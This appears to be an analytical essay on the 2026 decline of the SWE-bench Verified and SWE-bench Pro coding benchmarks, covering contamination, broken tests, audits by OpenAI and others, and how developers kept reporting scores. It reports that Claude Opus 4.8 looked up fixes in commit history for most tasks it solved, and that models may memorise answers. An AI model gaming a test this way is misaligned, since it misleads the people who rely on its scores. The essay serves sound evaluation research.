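The software researcher Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task, so nobody outside the company can work out how much each explanation contributes. If the verdicts were public, anyone could check whether the models that pass the flawed tasks use names and values that appear only in the original fix.

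Results on newer tasks are weak evidence that some of the high scores are specific to Verified. Pigott (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested seven models on 100 tasks that working engineers had written from scratch. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40% and Grok 4.6 scored between 32% and 34%. On Vals AI's version of Verified, Grok 4.6 scored 95.6% and Gemini 80%. The new test covers 11 programming languages and gives partial credit, so the reversal may reflect different skills rather than memorised answers. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to treat 95.6% as a general measure of programming ability.

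### Four and a half months with SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, had built SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI recommended it in February because contamination seemed rarer there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says one reason was to ground discussions of AI safety.

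Problems with Pro were public before OpenAI audited it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, removed Pro from its coding index in mid-June. Some models had copied the correct answer from the commit history, the record of past changes to a project's code.

Later that month, according to the software company Hyrax (2026), the makers of the code editor Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Looked-up fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix. Testers can prevent this cheating without changing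 the tasks, as Epoch AI does on Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off the network.

Flawed tasks are harder to fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on 8 July, describes how an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 tested. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 (34.1% of the 731) broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro four and a half months after making it.

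Some of the faults were the same as in Verified. In one task, the description asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed. Other faults made tasks too easy. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little.

The top score on Pro was 80.3%, which again is higher than a model could get if every broken task were impossible. A model with that score fails about 144 tasks, so if the engineers were right about all 249 tasks they called broken, it passed at least 105 of them. Lax tests could account for 69 of those passes, which leaves at least 36 tasks that the model passed despite some other fault.

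### Who kept reporting the scores

Developers responded differently. The table gives scores that two of them published after the February audit. The first three rows come from a compilation by R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, and the last comes from Anthropic's model report.

| Release in 2026 | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April) | Not given | 58.6% |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 93.9% | 77.8% |
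| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 (June) | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (24 July) | 96.0% | 79.2% |

OpenAI followed its own advice and reported only Pro for GPT-5.5. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI marked the score with an asterisk and a warning that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic kept reporting both benchmarks. In a footnote to its April release of Claude Opus 4.7, it acknowledged that its checks had flagged some tasks as possibly memorised, but said the model's lead over its predecessor held when those tasks were excluded. This supports the comparison between the two models but not the scores themselves.

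Anthropic's report on Opus 5 came out 16 days after OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro. The section with the scores mentions neither audit and gives no reason for still using the benchmarks. It still describes the tasks in Verified as "each verified by human engineers as solvable".

But Anthropic had begun to give the two benchmarks less prominence. The report's summary table leaves out Verified, and the report adds newer coding tests, such as DeepSWE, which has 113 tasks written from scratch. Neither benchmark appears in the text of Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. These documents run only to July, so they don't show whether Anthropic or other developers still reported either benchmark in the autumn.

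The independent testers gave different reasons for their decisions. Vals AI stopped running Verified on new models because scores had reached the ceiling, and did not mention the flawed tests. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still publishes results.

Researchers were slower to give up the benchmarks. In October, *TestJack* still called Verified the de facto standard for testing coding agents. A November paper, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), uses parts of both benchmarks. It uses the same 50 Verified tasks as an earlier study, apparently for the familiar reason of keeping results comparable. Such use can be legitimate, because a researcher comparing two versions of one agent on the same tasks may not need the absolute scores to be very meaningful.

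### An auditor with something to gain

OpenAI competes with the companies whose models do best on these benchmarks, and its own models were well behind on Pro. The Decoder reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and 64 to 84 on the other benchmarks. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's agent with Opus 4.8.

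The same happens with newer models. In Anthropic's own table, Opus 5 beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 79.2% to 64.6% on Pro but loses 68.8% to 72.7% on DeepSWE. The timing is also awkward, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the day after publishing the audit, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

This is a reason to want independent confirmation, and there is plenty. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presented a corrected release, for which 23 engineers spent 404 hours on problems that AI agents had flagged. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, though some of the repaired tasks may have had only minor faults. OpenAI had also criticised its own benchmark before it criticised Scale AI's. Its motives may have affected when it published and what it chose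 to audit, but the main finding about Pro holds up.

### Models as auditors

OpenAI's July audit relied heavily on AI agents, which were more lenient than the engineers. The two groups agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. This is limited evidence of accuracy because both groups reviewed the same preselected tasks, so their agreement can't show how many faults the first filter missed.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured the accuracy of model auditors more directly. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct patch would pass. A task's tests counted as too strict only if both models flagged them. On 206 tasks for which earlier evidence suggested the right answer, the pair flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

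The 4% false-alarm rate may be too low. Aggarwal and Hu chose sound tasks that at least 90% of the top submissions had solved, to be sure that they were sound, and tasks that are less obviously sound might cause more false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same two rates on its own as it did with the second model. GPT-6.1 Sol on its own caught 94% of the tasks with overly strict tests but wrongly flagged 18% of the sound ones.

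Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%). The 30 best public submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks could just be harder, so they had a model loosen the tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, 61% of which now passed.

Loosening a test can also let wrong patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither auditor had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. So the 61% probably includes some wrong patches, but the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that the strict tests had rejected many correct ones. If all the newly accepted patches were correct, the top submissions would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points.

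These flags make Claude Opus 5's 97% score look stranger, because with only 15 failures the model must have passed at least 102 (87%) of the 117 flagged tasks. Models have clearly become much better at passing tests that the task description doesn't fully explain, either by remembering the answer or by guessing what the test's author wanted.

### Why this went faster than in intrusion detection

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it and 11 months after outsiders published evidence that its tests accepted wrong patches. The intrusion-detection dataset KDD Cup 99 was still in common use two decades after its first detailed critique. This comparison slightly overstates how quickly AI developers gave up Verified, because Anthropic still reported Verified scores five months after the audit, and researchers used it for longer. Still, no intrusion-detection dataset lost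 as much standing as quickly.

One reason is that few organisations decide which coding scores the public sees. When OpenAI, Artificial Analysis or Vals AI drops a benchmark, it immediately disappears from a major launch or a popular ranking. In intrusion detection, authors and reviewers at dozens of journals would all have had to stop using or accepting the discredited datasets.

Running a new benchmark is also cheap. Vals AI lists an average cost of $1.29 per task for Claude Opus 5, or about $645 for all 500 tasks. The same tasks cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 96.4%. A tester can therefore produce a full set of baselines for a new benchmark in a few days without retraining any models, which removes much of the burden that discouraged switching in the worked model of lock-in.

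Developers who stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified also lost less comparability than it might seem, because they had not all run the test in the same way. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The software that runs a model matters even more. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% with a simple agent and 76.4% with OpenAI's own agent.

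Models can now do much of the auditing. The first thorough check of CIC-IDS2017 took four years to appear because someone had to read the source code and inspect the traffic by hand. Aggarwal and Hu needed one call to each of two models per task, which makes it practical to check a whole benchmark soon after its release. OpenAI says better models make such flaws easier to find, though it still used engineers to confirm them.

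Saturation probably hastened the end of Verified, as it did with Cybench, but it explains OpenAI's decisions less well. The best score on Verified was about 81% when the company abandoned it, and OpenAI's own models had plenty of room to improve on Pro.

No single benchmark has replaced the two. In July, OpenAI recommended no replacement and asked experienced developers to write new tasks. Researchers can now choose between the original Pro, at least two corrected releases, DeepSWE and tests such as Pigott's, in which 76 of the 100 tasks are private to limit contamination. Companies also use tests that nobody else can run. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark, Expert-SWE, but did not say what its tasks contain or who checked them.
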